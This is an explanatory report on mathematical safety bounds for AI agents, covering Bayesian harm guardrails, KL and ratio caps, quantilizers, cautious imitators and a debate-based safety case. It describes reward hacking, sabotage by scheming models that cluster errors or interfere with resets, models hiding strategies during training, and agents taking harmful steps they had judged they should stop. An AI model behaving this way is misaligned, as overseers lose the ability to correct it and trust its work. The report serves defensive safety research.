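In November 2025, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) announced that the £59 million programme would end its machine-learning strand, because Dalrymple now expected ordinary AI models to acquire many of the necessary abilities soon anyway. ARIA moved that strand's £18 million to tools for mathematical modeling and proof, and cancelled the second phase of its trials on physical systems such as power grids. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on Android devices.

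The original plan was also meant to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers. Ammann, who now directs the programme, judges in the revised plan of May 2026 (*Safeguarded AI*) that timely international agreement on this has become less likely. None of these reasons is a technical failure of the method. But the programme, which is due to finish at the end of 2027, now concentrates on software, where a world model is easiest to write. It will therefore probably do more for sandboxes than for agents that deal with people.

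### A bound from cautious theories

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) shows how to put an upper limit on the probability that an action causes harm, even though developers may be unsure which world model is right. The method assumes that one model in a set is correct. The average estimate of harm across the set may be badly wrong if most of the models disagree with the correct one. The highest estimate can't be lower than the correct model's, so it is a safe upper limit. But a large enough set will include a model that predicts disaster from every action, so the method first removes models that the evidence has made implausible.

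Each theory predicts observations and gives a probability of harm for each action. The system starts with a prior probability P(i) for each theory i and updates it by Bayes' rule to a posterior probability P(i | D), where D is the data so far. It then ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps theory i if

P(i | D) ≥ α × (total posterior probability of i and every theory ranked above it)

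The developer chooses α, and a smaller α keeps more theories. Let i* be the true theory. The theorem is that if α < δ × P(i*), then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every time and for every proposed action,

P(harm | i*) ≤ the highest P(harm | i) among the theories kept

A guardrail can therefore block any action whose highest estimate exceeds a chosen limit.

The proof relies on the true theory, i*, having generated the data. The expected value of 1/P(i* | D) therefore never rises as data arrive, and a positive quantity with this property has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value. So with at least 95% probability, i* always keeps more than a twentieth of its prior probability, and a cutoff below that level never removes it.

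The observations don't have to be independent, so the bound still holds when the agent changes its surroundings or an attacker adapts to the guardrail, as long as the true theory describes that behavior. The theorem has four other conditions.

- The true theory is among the candidates, and its prior probability is not zero.
- The candidates can be numbered one by one, even if there are infinitely many.
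- The system calculates the posterior probabilities exactly.
- Harm is a yes-or-no event to which every theory gives a probability.

Bengio and colleagues plan to approximate the posterior probabilities with neural networks, so the third condition would fail in practice. They warn that the agent proposing the actions might learn to exploit errors in the estimates, and they leave correcting for this as an open problem.

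If the observations are independent draws from one distribution, and no two theories predict the same distribution, the posterior probability of the true theory approaches 1. The cautious estimate then converges to the true probability of harm. Without those conditions, a false theory can remain plausible indefinitely if its predictions match the true theory's.

### Three theories and one risky action

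Suppose an agent wants to run a script that reorganizes a customer database. It can first test the script on a copy, and each test either runs cleanly or produces a warning. There are three theories about the script.

| Theory | Prior probability | Chance of a warning per rehearsal | Chance of harm in the real run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 60% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Fragile | 30% | 10% | 5% |
| Dangerous | 10% | 30% | 40% |

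The guardrail blocks any action with an estimated risk above 1%, and α is 0.004. The theorem limits the chance that the system ever drops the true theory to at most α/P(i*), which is 4% if the script is dangerous and 1.3% if it is fragile. The next table shows what happens if every rehearsal is clean. The average estimate weights each theory's risk by its posterior probability.

| Clean rehearsals | Sound | Fragile | Dangerous | Average estimate | Cautious estimate |
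|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 5.6% | 40% |
| 10 | 83.5% | 16.1% | 0.43% | 1.1% | 40% |
| 11 | 84.8% | 14.9% | 0.31% | 0.95% | 5% |
| 50 | 99.6% | 0.42% | below 0.001% | 0.12% | 5% |
| 51 | 99.6% | 0.39% | below 0.001% | 0.12% | 0.1% |

The cautious estimate falls in steps, each time a theory drops below the cutoff. The guardrail permits the script after 51 clean rehearsals, while a guardrail based on the average would permit it after 11. If the script is fragile, the chance of 11 clean rehearsals in a row is 31%, and the chance of 51 is 0.5%.

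A dropped theory can also return. If the 52nd rehearsal produces a warning, the fragile theory's posterior probability rises to nearly 4%, and the guardrail blocks the script again. Removing the theory a second time would take 24 more clean rehearsals.

### When caution blocks everything

Now suppose the danger lies in a link to the payment system, which the copy of the database doesn't have. The dangerous theory then predicts warnings in 1% of rehearsals, just as the sound theory does. Clean rehearsals can still rule out the fragile theory, but they don't change the ratio between the other two. The dangerous theory's posterior probability rises towards one in seven, and the cautious estimate stays at 40% however many rehearsals are clean. A developer could exclude the dangerous theory by raising α above one in seven, but with a prior of 10% the theorem would then give no protection if that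 theory were true.

A developer who wants 95% confidence even if the true theory had a prior of only one in a million needs an α just under 5 × 10^−8. In the original example, this raises the number of clean rehearsals needed from 51 to 170, which is not a serious problem in itself. A small α is a problem because it also admits more theories that no available test can distinguish from the truth.

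Sometimes this persistence is useful. One theory may predict when harm occurs, while another predicts when somebody records it. The two make the same predictions as long as the records are accurate, so with a small enough α both stay in the set. If the true theory counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper, before any data could distinguish the two theories.

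Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers and 1,024 possible payout rules. The agent could play up to 25 rounds, and the machine exploded if a payout exceeded a threshold. Over 10,000 episodes, a guardrail with a very small α rarely allowed an explosion but blocked almost every action. With α near 1, it rarely blocked anything and usually underestimated the risk of actions with a 50% chance of causing an explosion. Intermediate values did about as well as the average estimate, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that a developer can have both the guarantee and a useful agent.

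It also shows why the limit on each action's risk has to be strict. Even when one guardrail had access to the true theory, its agent often died with a limit of 10% per action. If every action carries a 10% risk, the agent has a 93% chance of dying within 25 rounds. A safety case would have to divide its risk budget among all the actions in a task.

The cautious estimate can also fail to improve if the agent has no safe way to learn. The guardrail blocks an action because one theory predicts harm, and the agent can't refute the theory without taking the action. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behavior, which would supply some of the missing evidence.

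### Whether the guarantee assumes its conclusion

The draft essay *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* argues that the bound is circular. The theorem requires the true theory to be among the candidates. The essay claims that, for an agent in an open-ended setting, checking this means checking that the system's model of the world is adequate, which is the safety problem the bound was supposed to solve. It adds that if the true theory is missing, the bound provides no guarantee, not even an approximate one. The discussion forum LessWrong automatically rejected the essay under its rule against AI-written text, but that is no reason to dismiss the argument, which anyone can check against the theorem.

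The claim about approximation is mostly right. Bengio and colleagues describe a fallback for independent data: if the true theory is not among the candidates, the posterior probability concentrates on the candidates whose predictions are closest to it. But good predictions of the observations don't guarantee a good estimate of harm. In a variation on one of their examples, harm occurs whenever a fair coin lands heads, but the only candidate theories put the chance of heads at 30% and 70%, with equal priors. If α is 0.004, the system drops the 70% theory once tails lead heads by seven, which is certain to happen eventually. The guardrail then puts the risk at no more than 30%, although it is 50%.

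However, the charge of circularity is too strong. We can have reason to believe the true theory is on a list without knowing which one it is, and that reason can be unrelated to whether an action is safe. For example, the list could contain all computer programs that output probabilities, since programs can be numbered. If some program could in principle reproduce the world's probabilities, the true theory is on that list.

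But such a broad class makes the bound vacuous. Suppose the true theory is a program 1,000 bits long, and the prior halves with each bit. Its prior is then about 10^−301, and α has to be smaller still. Another program might copy the true theory and add that the next action causes a catastrophe. If this takes 100 more bits, its posterior probability is about 10^−30 times the true theory's, far above the cutoff. No past observation counts against it, and a similar program exists for every action, so the guardrail blocks them all. Dalrymple and colleagues also note that exact Bayesian reasoning usually takes too much computation to be practical.

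The developer therefore has to choose a narrower class of world models, and needs evidence that it still contains the true one. Such evidence may exist for a payment system with a written protocol, but the essay is right that collecting it for an agent with a browser and an email account would be most of the work of the safety case. Bengio and colleagues hope to relax this requirement with theories that explain only the part of the world relevant to a decision, but they list this as an open problem.

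### When the world leaves the model

Because a proof about a model stops applying when the model is wrong, Dalrymple and colleagues propose monitoring the system for signs of error. If the monitor finds any, it disables the main agent and hands control to a trusted backup, which brings the system to a safe state. ARIA's original plan also included a backup policy that would perform worse but have stronger guarantees in a wider range of situations.

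This works for errors that show up in the data before they do harm. How quickly they show up depends on their size. Suppose the model predicts a certain error message in 1% of steps, and the developer accepts a one-in-1,000 chance of a false alarm. A monitor that tests for the true rate needs about nine steps on average to detect the model's error if that rate is 30%, and about 525 if it is 3%. If the model omits a single irreversible event, such as the deletion of the only backup, the data may show no sign of the error before the event happens.

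Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest authorizing the agent for a limited period, after which it stops unless the verifier approves it again. They give a simple formula for why this helps. If the model is wrong with probability at most q per step, an agent proved safe in the model for n steps is safe in the real world with probability at least

(1 − q)^n

With q at one in 1,000, this is 95% for 51 steps but only 37% for 1,000. Renewing the authorization twenty times doesn't remove the accumulated risk unless each renewal includes new evidence that the model still fits.

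### Measuring the gap between model and world

Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, use the gap between the model and the world as the bound itself. Their agent chooses policies such as tax rates, and they measure its success by the welfare that citizens report. Later welfare counts for less, by a factor γ per step. The world follows the probabilities p, while the agent plans with a model p̂. The gap is

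d = the largest value, over all states s and actions a, of D(p(· | s, a) ‖ p̂(· | s, a))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much worse forecasts become when somebody uses p̂ in place of p. Let ΔW be the difference between the highest and lowest possible total welfare. Berdoz and Wattenhofer prove that if

d < ε² (1 − γ)⁴ / (8 ΔW²)

then there is a computable policy whose expected total welfare is within ε of the best possible.

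This condition is extremely strict. With γ = 0.9 and ε at a tenth of ΔW, d has to be below 1.25 × 10^−7. If a policy has a 50% chance of success, the model's estimate can be off by at most 0.025 percentage points. Measuring one such probability that precisely takes about 15 million trials. Berdoz and Wattenhofer themselves think such policies are unlikely to be the main tool for governing.

They therefore offer a weaker guarantee, using a filter that can be applied to any agent. An action counts as safe if the best available policy could still be expected to achieve a total welfare of at least ω afterward. The filter permits an action only if its estimated value exceeds a threshold by a margin that grows with d. Suppose welfare ranges from 0 to 1 per step and γ is 0.9, so the total is at most 10. With ω at 5, an action needs an estimated value of 5.5 plus the margin. If the model's worst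 error is one percentage point on a 50% chance, the margin is 2 before any allowance for sampling error. If the error is 2.25 points, the margin is 4.5, and virtually no action can pass.

The filter tolerates much larger errors than the first result does, and a poor model makes it refuse actions instead of permitting unsafe ones. But this protection depends on knowing d or an upper bound on it. Berdoz and Wattenhofer acknowledge that nobody can measure d exactly without knowing the true probabilities, and suggest using a conservative estimate.

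A developer could try to bound the divergence by scoring the model's forecasts on new data. The usual score is the average surprise, which is the sum of the divergence and the world's own randomness. Even a perfect model of a fair coin scores 0.69, so a developer can't detect a divergence of one in a million from the score alone. Repeating the same action from the same state would separate the divergence from the randomness, which is feasible for software and nearly impossible for tax rates. Even for software, the 4,000 logged uses per action in Baheri and Wei's file-system example would leave an error of up to 2.8 points, which is too large for the filter above.

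The maximum over all states and actions is even harder to establish, because data cover only situations that have occurred. An agent that searches for highly rated actions will also tend to find cases where the model is too optimistic. If the model assigns zero probability to something that can happen, even in a single state, d is infinite and the filter would block every action in every state.

The most realistic workaround is to measure d only within a narrow operating domain and to treat every exit from it as harm. For the invoice agent described earlier, the domain might contain a few dozen kinds of payment request, and engineers could replay each kind many times in a copy of the accounting software.

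## Limits on departure from a trusted policy

A developer who can't model the world well enough for a proof may still have a policy for choosing actions that has worked safely in it. This trusted policy might be that of the staff who did the job before, or of an older model with a good record. If the trusted policy rarely causes harm, and a new agent can depart from it only so far, the harm the agent can cause is limited too. The bound is a limit on the distance between the two policies, and the protection it gives depends heavily on how the developer measures that distance.

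### Sampling from the trusted policy's best actions

An agent that always takes the highest-scoring action will take a harmful action whenever that action wrongly scores highest. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer (2016) instead picks at random from the highest-scoring fraction q of the actions that the trusted policy might take.

Let T(a) be the probability that the trusted policy takes action a. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected usefulness, keeps the most useful ones until their probabilities add up to q, and chooses among those in proportion to T. Each action it keeps becomes at most 1/q times as likely as before, and the rest become impossible. If Q(a) is the quantilizer's probability of taking a, then

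Q(a) ≤ T(a)/q for every action a

Multiplying both sides by the harm of each action, which is never negative, and adding up gives

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the trusted policy

With q = 0.01, the probability of a one-in-a-million harm rises to at most one in ten thousand. The derivation does not use the usefulness score, so the limit holds even if somebody designed the score to favor harm. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), Taylor also showed that quantilizing is the best strategy among those that keep harm within this limit.

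Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that the guarantee disappears if the score can miss unlimited benefits as well as harms. The trusted policy's hidden benefits and harms might then cancel out on average, while the quantilizer keeps only the harmful actions. A safety case therefore has to count harms without subtracting benefits. Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple control tasks and games with misleading scores. They outperformed score-maximizing agents in all three, but clearly outperformed plain imitation of human players in only one.

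Best-of-N sampling, a common technique for language models, gives a similar limit. The system draws N answers from the trusted model and uses the one with the highest score. An answer must be drawn to be chosen, so no answer becomes more than N times as likely as it was under the trusted model. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, calculated the highest reward a model can reach at a given average distance from its starting point. Best-of-N came close to that maximum on two tasks, while two standard training algorithms fell well short. A cap on the probability ratio may therefore reduce usefulness only slightly, although best-of-N needs N times as much computation for each answer.

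### Why a limit on the average is weaker

Developers mostly use a different distance. When they train a language model by reinforcement learning, they commonly penalize its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the model they started with:

KL = Σ P(a) × ln(P(a)/T(a))

The KL divergence of a new policy from a trusted one is the average, over the new policy's own actions, of the logarithm of the ratio of the new policy's probability to the trusted policy's, measured in nats. A penalty on this divergence is the usual defense against reward hacking, in which a model exploits errors in its reward. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports better results from steering training towards regions where the reward is more accurate.

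An average can conceal a very large ratio for one event. Suppose the trusted policy causes an event with probability 10^−6 and the agent causes it with probability p. The agent's KL divergence must then be at least

p × ln(p/10^−6) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − 10^−6))

A limit of 5 nats lets an event with a one-in-a-million chance under the trusted policy happen up to about 41% of the time. Holding the event to one in ten thousand would require a limit below 0.0004 nats, which leaves room for almost no change from the trusted policy.

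A quantilizer that samples from the best 1 in 148 of the trusted policy's actions is also 5 nats away, because ln 148 is about 5. The table gives its distance under four measures and, for each, the highest probability the event could have under any other agent at the same distance.

| Distance | Value for this quantilizer | Highest probability of the event |
|---|---|---|
| Largest probability ratio | 148 | 0.015% |
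| Chi-squared divergence (the average ratio, minus 1) | 147 | 1.2% |
| KL divergence | 5 nats | 41% |
| Total variation distance | 0.993 | 99.3% |

In line with this ranking, *Correlated Proxies* (2024) found that penalizing chi-squared divergence often prevented reward hacking better than penalizing KL divergence.

KL limits do even worse when a few outcomes are enormously harmful. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if a quantity has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are not very rare, a policy can raise its average without limit while the KL divergence stays close to zero. The paper is about reward, but the theorem applies equally to harm. Suppose the trusted policy loses more than t thousand dollars with probability 1/t² for t ≥ 1, so it loses $2,000 on average. An agent that raises the chance of a billion-dollar loss from 10^−12 to 10^−5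 adds at least $10,000 to the average loss, with a KL divergence of only 0.00015 nats. A ratio cap of 2 would limit the average loss to at most $4,000.

These are worst cases, and an ideally trained agent would do better. The policy that best balances reward against a KL penalty of strength λ makes each action's probability proportional to T(a) × e^(reward/λ). If rewards range from 0 to 1 and λ is 0.2, no action can become more than about 148 times as likely as it is under T. But real training doesn't reach this ideal, as the shortfall measured by Monteiro Paes and colleagues shows, so a developer has to check the ratio directly instead of deducing it from the penalty.

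### How the limit grows over a task

Probability ratios multiply from step to step. If a limit allows each step of a task to be up to 1.1 times as likely as under the trusted policy, a sequence of 100 steps can be 1.1^100, or about 13,800, times as likely. An accident with a one-in-a-million chance under the trusted policy could then happen 1.4% of the time, and after 145 steps the bound on its probability reaches 100%. To keep the total ratio at 100 over 10,000 tokens, which an agent can easily write during one task, the average ratio per token has to stay below 1.0005, which would make the agent nearly identical to the trusted policy.

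Ranking whole plans instead of single steps avoids this growth, because the factor of 1/q then applies only once. However, the agent must draft many complete plans and commit to one before acting, which is difficult when the right next step depends on what the last one reveals. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizers to decisions over many steps and gives an efficient algorithm, but it requires a finite set of states and relies on an independence assumption about costs.

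Ratios also multiply over training. *Bounded Ratio Reinforcement Learning* (2026) caps the ratio directly, but relative to the previous version of the policy. With a cap of 1.2 per update, fifty updates could make an action 9,100 times as likely as it was at the start.

### When the trusted policy is a learned imitation

Nobody can write down the probability of everything a human employee might do, so developers train a model to imitate people and measure the agent's distance from the imitator. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that an agent can be close to the imitator but far from the people it imitates. Suppose those people would never wipe a certain disk, but the imitator does so 1% of the time. The imitator is still an excellent model of them, at a distance of 0.01 nats. An agent that copies the imitator exactly is at a distance of zero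 from it, and also wipes the disk 1% of the time.

Unfamiliar situations make this much worse. Cohen and colleagues study an idealized imitator that considers every computer program that could describe the people's behavior and gives shorter programs more weight. For each program, there is a variant that behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, and then maximizes reward. If describing the event and the switch to maximizing reward takes Δ extra bits, the variant starts with at least 2^−Δ times the original's weight. The two programs make identical predictions until the event, so no amount of data from before it changes this ratio. An agent that waits for the event and then maximizes reward is therefore at most Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats, from the imitator.

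More training data helps very little, since new events that are simple to describe keep occurring. A KL limit would rule out this strategy only if it were smaller than the length of a short program. Similar programs, which made the cautious guardrail in the previous section block everything, make a KL limit permit nearly everything.

No real model is an imitator of this kind, so Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on the open language model Mixtral. An agent played a teacher in a chat and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. Mixtral wrote the student's replies and also served as the imitator of a teacher. The agent had a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

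With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The agent used much of its budget on the first few silences, after which Mixtral predicted more silence, so continuing used little more of the budget. With 10 nats it did the same less consistently. If the agent reliably produces a behavior within 10 nats, the imitator must give that behavior a probability of at least about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. In longer chats with the same total budget, empty replies were at least as frequent, so they advise developers to consider total divergence rather than divergence per token.

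The resulting behavior was harmless, and the models were weak. The result supports the claim that an agent can push an imitator into a simple, non-human pattern with only a small departure from the trusted policy, but it doesn't show whether a capable agent would use this to escape control.

### What asking for help repairs

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator that keeps several plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the person for help.

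Suppose an agent is answering a customer's complaint, and there are three plausible models of the employee it imitates.

| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Cautious imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give a refund | 90% | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| Ask for details | 10% | 15% | 30% | 10% |
| Close the account | 0% | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Ask the employee | | | | 30% |

In unfamiliar situations the models' predictions differ more, so the imitator queries the employee more often instead of assigning probability to strange actions. If one of the models is correct, the imitator never makes an action more likely than the employee would. A policy that stays within a KL limit relative to the imitator then also stays within that limit relative to the employee, and it cannot take an action that the employee would never take.

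The rule for keeping models is the same one Bengio and colleagues used for theories of harm, and it also requires the truth to be among the candidates. The repair does not fix the weakness of averages either. If the employee does something once in a million times, a limit of 5 nats may still allow that action 41% of the time. A ratio cap would work much better with this imitator, because capping the ratio at 100 relative to the imitator also caps it at 100 relative to the employee.

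*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) proves that an imitator's requests for help become rarer over time. In a simulation of a travel agent who recommends restaurants, the imitator asked for help about 487 times in roughly 12,300 recommendations, and no client left. The theorem limits the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking. With the simulation's settings and equal priors, that limit is about 10^50, which is too loose for a developer to use in deciding how many staff to keep on hand.

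*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) gives a related result for an agent that asks a mentor for help in situations unlike any it has experienced. The agent performs nearly as well as the mentor, even where some mistakes are irreparable, and gradually stops needing help. Calculating the cautious imitator's probabilities for language models is still an open problem. Comparing several separately trained models might approximate them, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because all the models might miss the same possibility.

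### Setting the cap from data

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, choose the ratio cap using the trusted policy's past actions and outcomes. They weight each outcome by how much more likely the new policy would be than the trusted policy to take the action that led to it. They start with a cap that reproduces the trusted policy and raise it until the weighted failure rate, plus an allowance for an unseen worst case, reaches the user's risk tolerance. The agent then proposes actions, and a filter rejects some at random so that the final probabilities stay within the cap.

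The method keeps the average risk at or below the tolerance plus a term that is small if no single data point affects the cap much. In tests on choosing training data, it held the rate of rule violations to a target of 20%. In a task that imitates the design of biological molecules, more than 80% of an unrestricted model's proposals were soon unusable. Tolerances above 60% stabilized the search and slightly improved the results, because the model wasted fewer attempts.

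Such tolerances are acceptable for failed experiments but far too high for serious harm. If the tolerance is one in 10,000 and some actions become 100 times as likely as before, the worst-case allowance alone requires about a million logged actions, none of them harmful. The guarantee also assumes that the situations the agent meets stay the same, and it limits only the average risk across them, so the risk in a particular situation may be much higher.

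### What the distance leaves out

A developer can compute the distance exactly for any given output, because language models assign a probability to every token. If the cap covers everything the agent writes, it also covers whatever the text causes, including effects that nobody thought to list. That is an advantage over the uncertainty sets learned from logs. But harmless changes of wording also count toward the cap.

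The limit on the agent's rate of harm is the cap times the trusted policy's rate, so a safety case needs an estimate of the trusted policy's rate. If 10,000 test tasks without harm support a limit of 0.03% for the trusted policy, a cap of 100 raises the limit to 3% for the agent. The estimate also has to hold for the inputs the agent will meet. If a prompt injection makes the trusted model misbehave 10% of the time, a cap of 100 gives no protection against it, because 100 times 10% is more than 100%.

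A cap also treats a brilliant action the same as a disastrous one if the trusted policy would almost never take either. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves a related result about training with an imperfect automatic checker. Training that relies only on the checker's verdicts can't guarantee fewer wrongly accepted answers without losing correct ones, even with a penalty on distance from a reference policy. An agent held close to human behavior will therefore miss some of the discoveries that people want from advanced AI.

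Harm can also build up from ordinary actions. Suppose an employee rents an extra server in half of the cases where it might help, and an agent does so every time. The ratio of their probabilities is only 2 at each step, but the employee would rent 40 in a row only about once in a trillion times. A cap on the ratio over the whole task would prevent this, but it would also make the agent almost a copy of the employee.

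Even that cap fails if many agents cause the harm together. A thousand agents could each rent one server exactly as the employee would, at a distance of zero, and jointly control far more computing power than anyone intended. The behavior specification in *SIGMA* (2026) warns of this pattern, in which no single acquisition looks dangerous but the accumulation escapes oversight. To catch it, a developer has to add up what all the agents acquire.

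## Limits on the harm and number of errors

A developer can accept some errors from an agent but keep their total harm low, instead of holding the agent close to a trusted policy. This works if no single error does serious damage and people correct errors before they add up. The bound then combines a limit on the harm of each error with a limit on the number of errors.

### The low-stakes condition

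In *low stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano defines a situation as low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters, only the model's average behavior over long periods. Developers can then keep retraining the model on the decisions it actually faces. When its inputs change, the model may behave badly for a while, but it can't do much damage before retraining corrects it.

Let ρ be the most that one decision can cost, provided that every later decision is a good one. Let k be the number of decisions the model makes before training takes account of a given one, and T the total number of decisions. Christiano's goal is to keep the loss, compared with a perfectly aligned model, within a constant multiple of

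ρ × k × √T

In control terms, ρ limits the peak of the disturbance, and the formula limits its total (here a plain sum, not a sum of squares). A peak limit alone can't limit the total, because small errors could continue forever, so the limit on the total also depends on continued training. That limit grows with √T, which is slower than T, so the average loss per decision shrinks.

The speed of correction matters as much as the size of the errors. With ρ at $1,000, T at a million and the constant at 1, the limit is $1 million if training takes account of each decision before the next one. If training lags by 1,000 decisions, the limit is $1 billion, which is the total cost if all million decisions go as badly as possible.

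The mathematics behind the formula covers only convex training problems, where training can't get stuck at a false low point. Christiano argues less formally that neural networks should behave similarly. The argument also assumes that the objective scores every decision correctly and that AI systems can't quickly corrupt their training or take control from people. Even then, Christiano warns, a situation can deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces", none of which people understand. The condition gives people time to correct errors, but they still have to recognize them.

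### Harm multiplied by count

If an agent takes n actions, each has a probability ε of being an error, and no error costs more than ρ, then

expected loss ≤ n × ε × ρ

For a million actions, an error rate of 0.0001 and at most $1,000 of damage per error, the expected loss is at most $100,000.

A kind of irreversible error that costs $1 billion and occurs once in a million actions would happen once on average, adding $1 billion to the expected loss. That is 10,000 times the limit on everything else. To bring its expected cost down to $100,000, the developer would need a rate of one in ten billion actions. Testing can't realistically establish a rate that low, so the developer has to make the error impossible some other way, such as by withholding a permission the agent would need to make it.

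The formula holds even if errors depend on one another, but the average can then be misleading. If errors are independent, the agent makes about 100, and almost never more than 150. If instead there is a one-in-10,000 chance that a shared flaw turns all million actions into errors, the expected loss is still $100,000, but the actual loss is either nothing or $1 billion. To show that a large loss is unlikely, a safety case therefore also needs evidence about how errors cluster.

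### A safety case based on debate

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) builds a safety argument on the low-stakes condition. In its example, an AI company uses a slightly superhuman model for AI research. One copy advises the staff and can't run code. Another works as an agent in a data center with no outside connection. Developers send the agent a question, and it works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, on something that would take people one or two weeks. It then returns a research paper, and the developers reset the data center. The main danger the sketch examines is sabotage, such as a research paper with faked results.

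The company trains the model through debate. Two AI systems argue over an answer, a simulated human judge decides which is right, and the systems earn reward based on that decision. In the intended version, one system breaks its answer into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. The designers want honesty to be the best strategy for both. The safety case has four claims.

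1. Training has brought the systems close to their best strategies.
2. Systems that play close to their best strategies give wrong answers in at most a small share of cases, ε′.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit, ε, while the company uses the model.
4. At that rate, the agent can't commit enough errors to cause an unacceptable outcome.

A model may behave differently once training ends, either because its tasks change or because it was only pretending to be aligned, so training must continue. Every answer and action therefore goes through a debate, and the company retrains the model every k steps. As a stricter check on the final paper, a specially trained version of the model debates it several times, and developers use the paper only if it passes every time.

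Because training leaves some errors, Buhl and colleagues add a term to Christiano's formula, making the loss at most a constant multiple of

ρk√T + ρε′T

The new term again multiplies the harm per error by the number of errors. With the earlier figures, it is $100,000 after a million decisions. The first term is $1 million even with immediate retraining, and the new term exceeds it only after 100 million decisions.

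For the fourth claim, Buhl and colleagues pessimistically assume that every error is the most harmful one available, and ask how many errors, Z, sabotage would take. Suppose a run has 10,000 actions and ε is 0.001, so the agent makes ten errors per run on average, and Z is 30. If errors are independent, a run has about a one-in-four-million chance of reaching 30. If they can cluster, up to one run in three could reach 30 with the same average.

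A scheming model would have good reason to cluster its errors. Buhl and colleagues' argument requires each run to be isolated from the others, so the developers reset the data center. Buhl and colleagues add that the model might interfere with the reset, or that copies of it might coordinate without communicating because they share the same underlying system.

They also leave several other assumptions open:

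- The model doesn't hide good strategies during training to keep training from reinforcing them. Nobody yet knows how to get robust evidence of this, which they call a major gap.
- A debater can't win with an argument whose flaw would take too much computation to find. They hope a new form of debate will ensure this, but it works only for questions whose answers don't depend on tiny changes in the estimated probabilities.
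- Human judges have no serious systematic biases. Random mistakes should average out in training.
- Somebody can define what counts as one action. Both ε and Z count actions, so neither means much if a single action might be anything from one keystroke to a long program.

Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument "is not strong with current techniques" and doubt that the low-stakes condition will hold for the most dangerous superhuman systems. The sketch has one advantage over most AI safety cases, which is that its main evidence concerns how the company trains the model. This partly answers the complaint by Feakins and colleagues that such cases begin when the model is finished.

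### Which actions are reversible

The limit on harm per error depends on what people can repair. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for undoing an action exactly. There must be a complete record of the earlier state. Whoever the agent acts for must be able to restore that state without anyone else's help. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change.

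One paper sorts 536 agent tools into five classes by reversibility. About 62% fall into the most reversible class, which includes tools that only read, and 21.5% into the least reversible. Sending content to outsiders always belongs in the least reversible class, because deleting a message doesn't make its readers forget it. Unrecognized tool calls also go there, which is a sensible default.

People can disagree about these labels. Sufi reviewed 148 of the tools, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, and only 75 of the ratings matched the original labels. Sufi rated 67 tools as less reversible than the original labels did, and six as more reversible. Many disagreements came from different assumptions about who might see a change or who could repair it. A developer therefore has to settle these assumptions for each place where the agent works, rather than copy a label from a list.

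Undoing an action can also do harm. In tests by Waghmare and Sufi, restoring a file to its state before the agent's edit erased a colleague's later work. Merging the versions kept that work when the edits were in separate paragraphs, but the system left conflicts between overlapping edits for someone to resolve.

In actual use, irreversible actions seem to be fairly rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls, and Claude classified 0.8% of them as apparently irreversible. At that rate, a million actions would include about 8,000 irreversible ones, and with an error rate of 0.0001, about one of these would be an error. Most such errors would be small, like a mistaken email to a customer. But Anthropic examined each call separately, so its figure can't include harm that several reversible steps cause together.

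The agent itself is a poor judge of what it can safely do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case in which a user told an agent to cancel "my job". The agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, although it could have been someone else's. Even an agent that judges correctly may not act on its judgment. *SEAM* (2026) asked models whether to proceed with a harmful step, then ran them as agents on the same task. When a model had answered that it should stop, it still took the step in 16% to 68% of cases, depending on the model and its reasoning setting.

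### Copies that fail together

Independent errors partly cancel or at least spread out over time, but copies of one model share its flaws. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, gave groups of agents a choice between two servers. In the final round, nine agents each had one job left. One server could take six jobs and the other two, so the group could have finished eight.

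All nine agents read the same record showing that the larger server had recovered. In all 24 groups that used Claude Haiku 5.5 and knew how recovery worked, all nine chose that server, so they finished six jobs and left the other server idle. Giving each agent a different number, without saying what it was for, spread out the choices of two other models. The agents therefore chose alike partly because they had identical inputs, which a developer can change.

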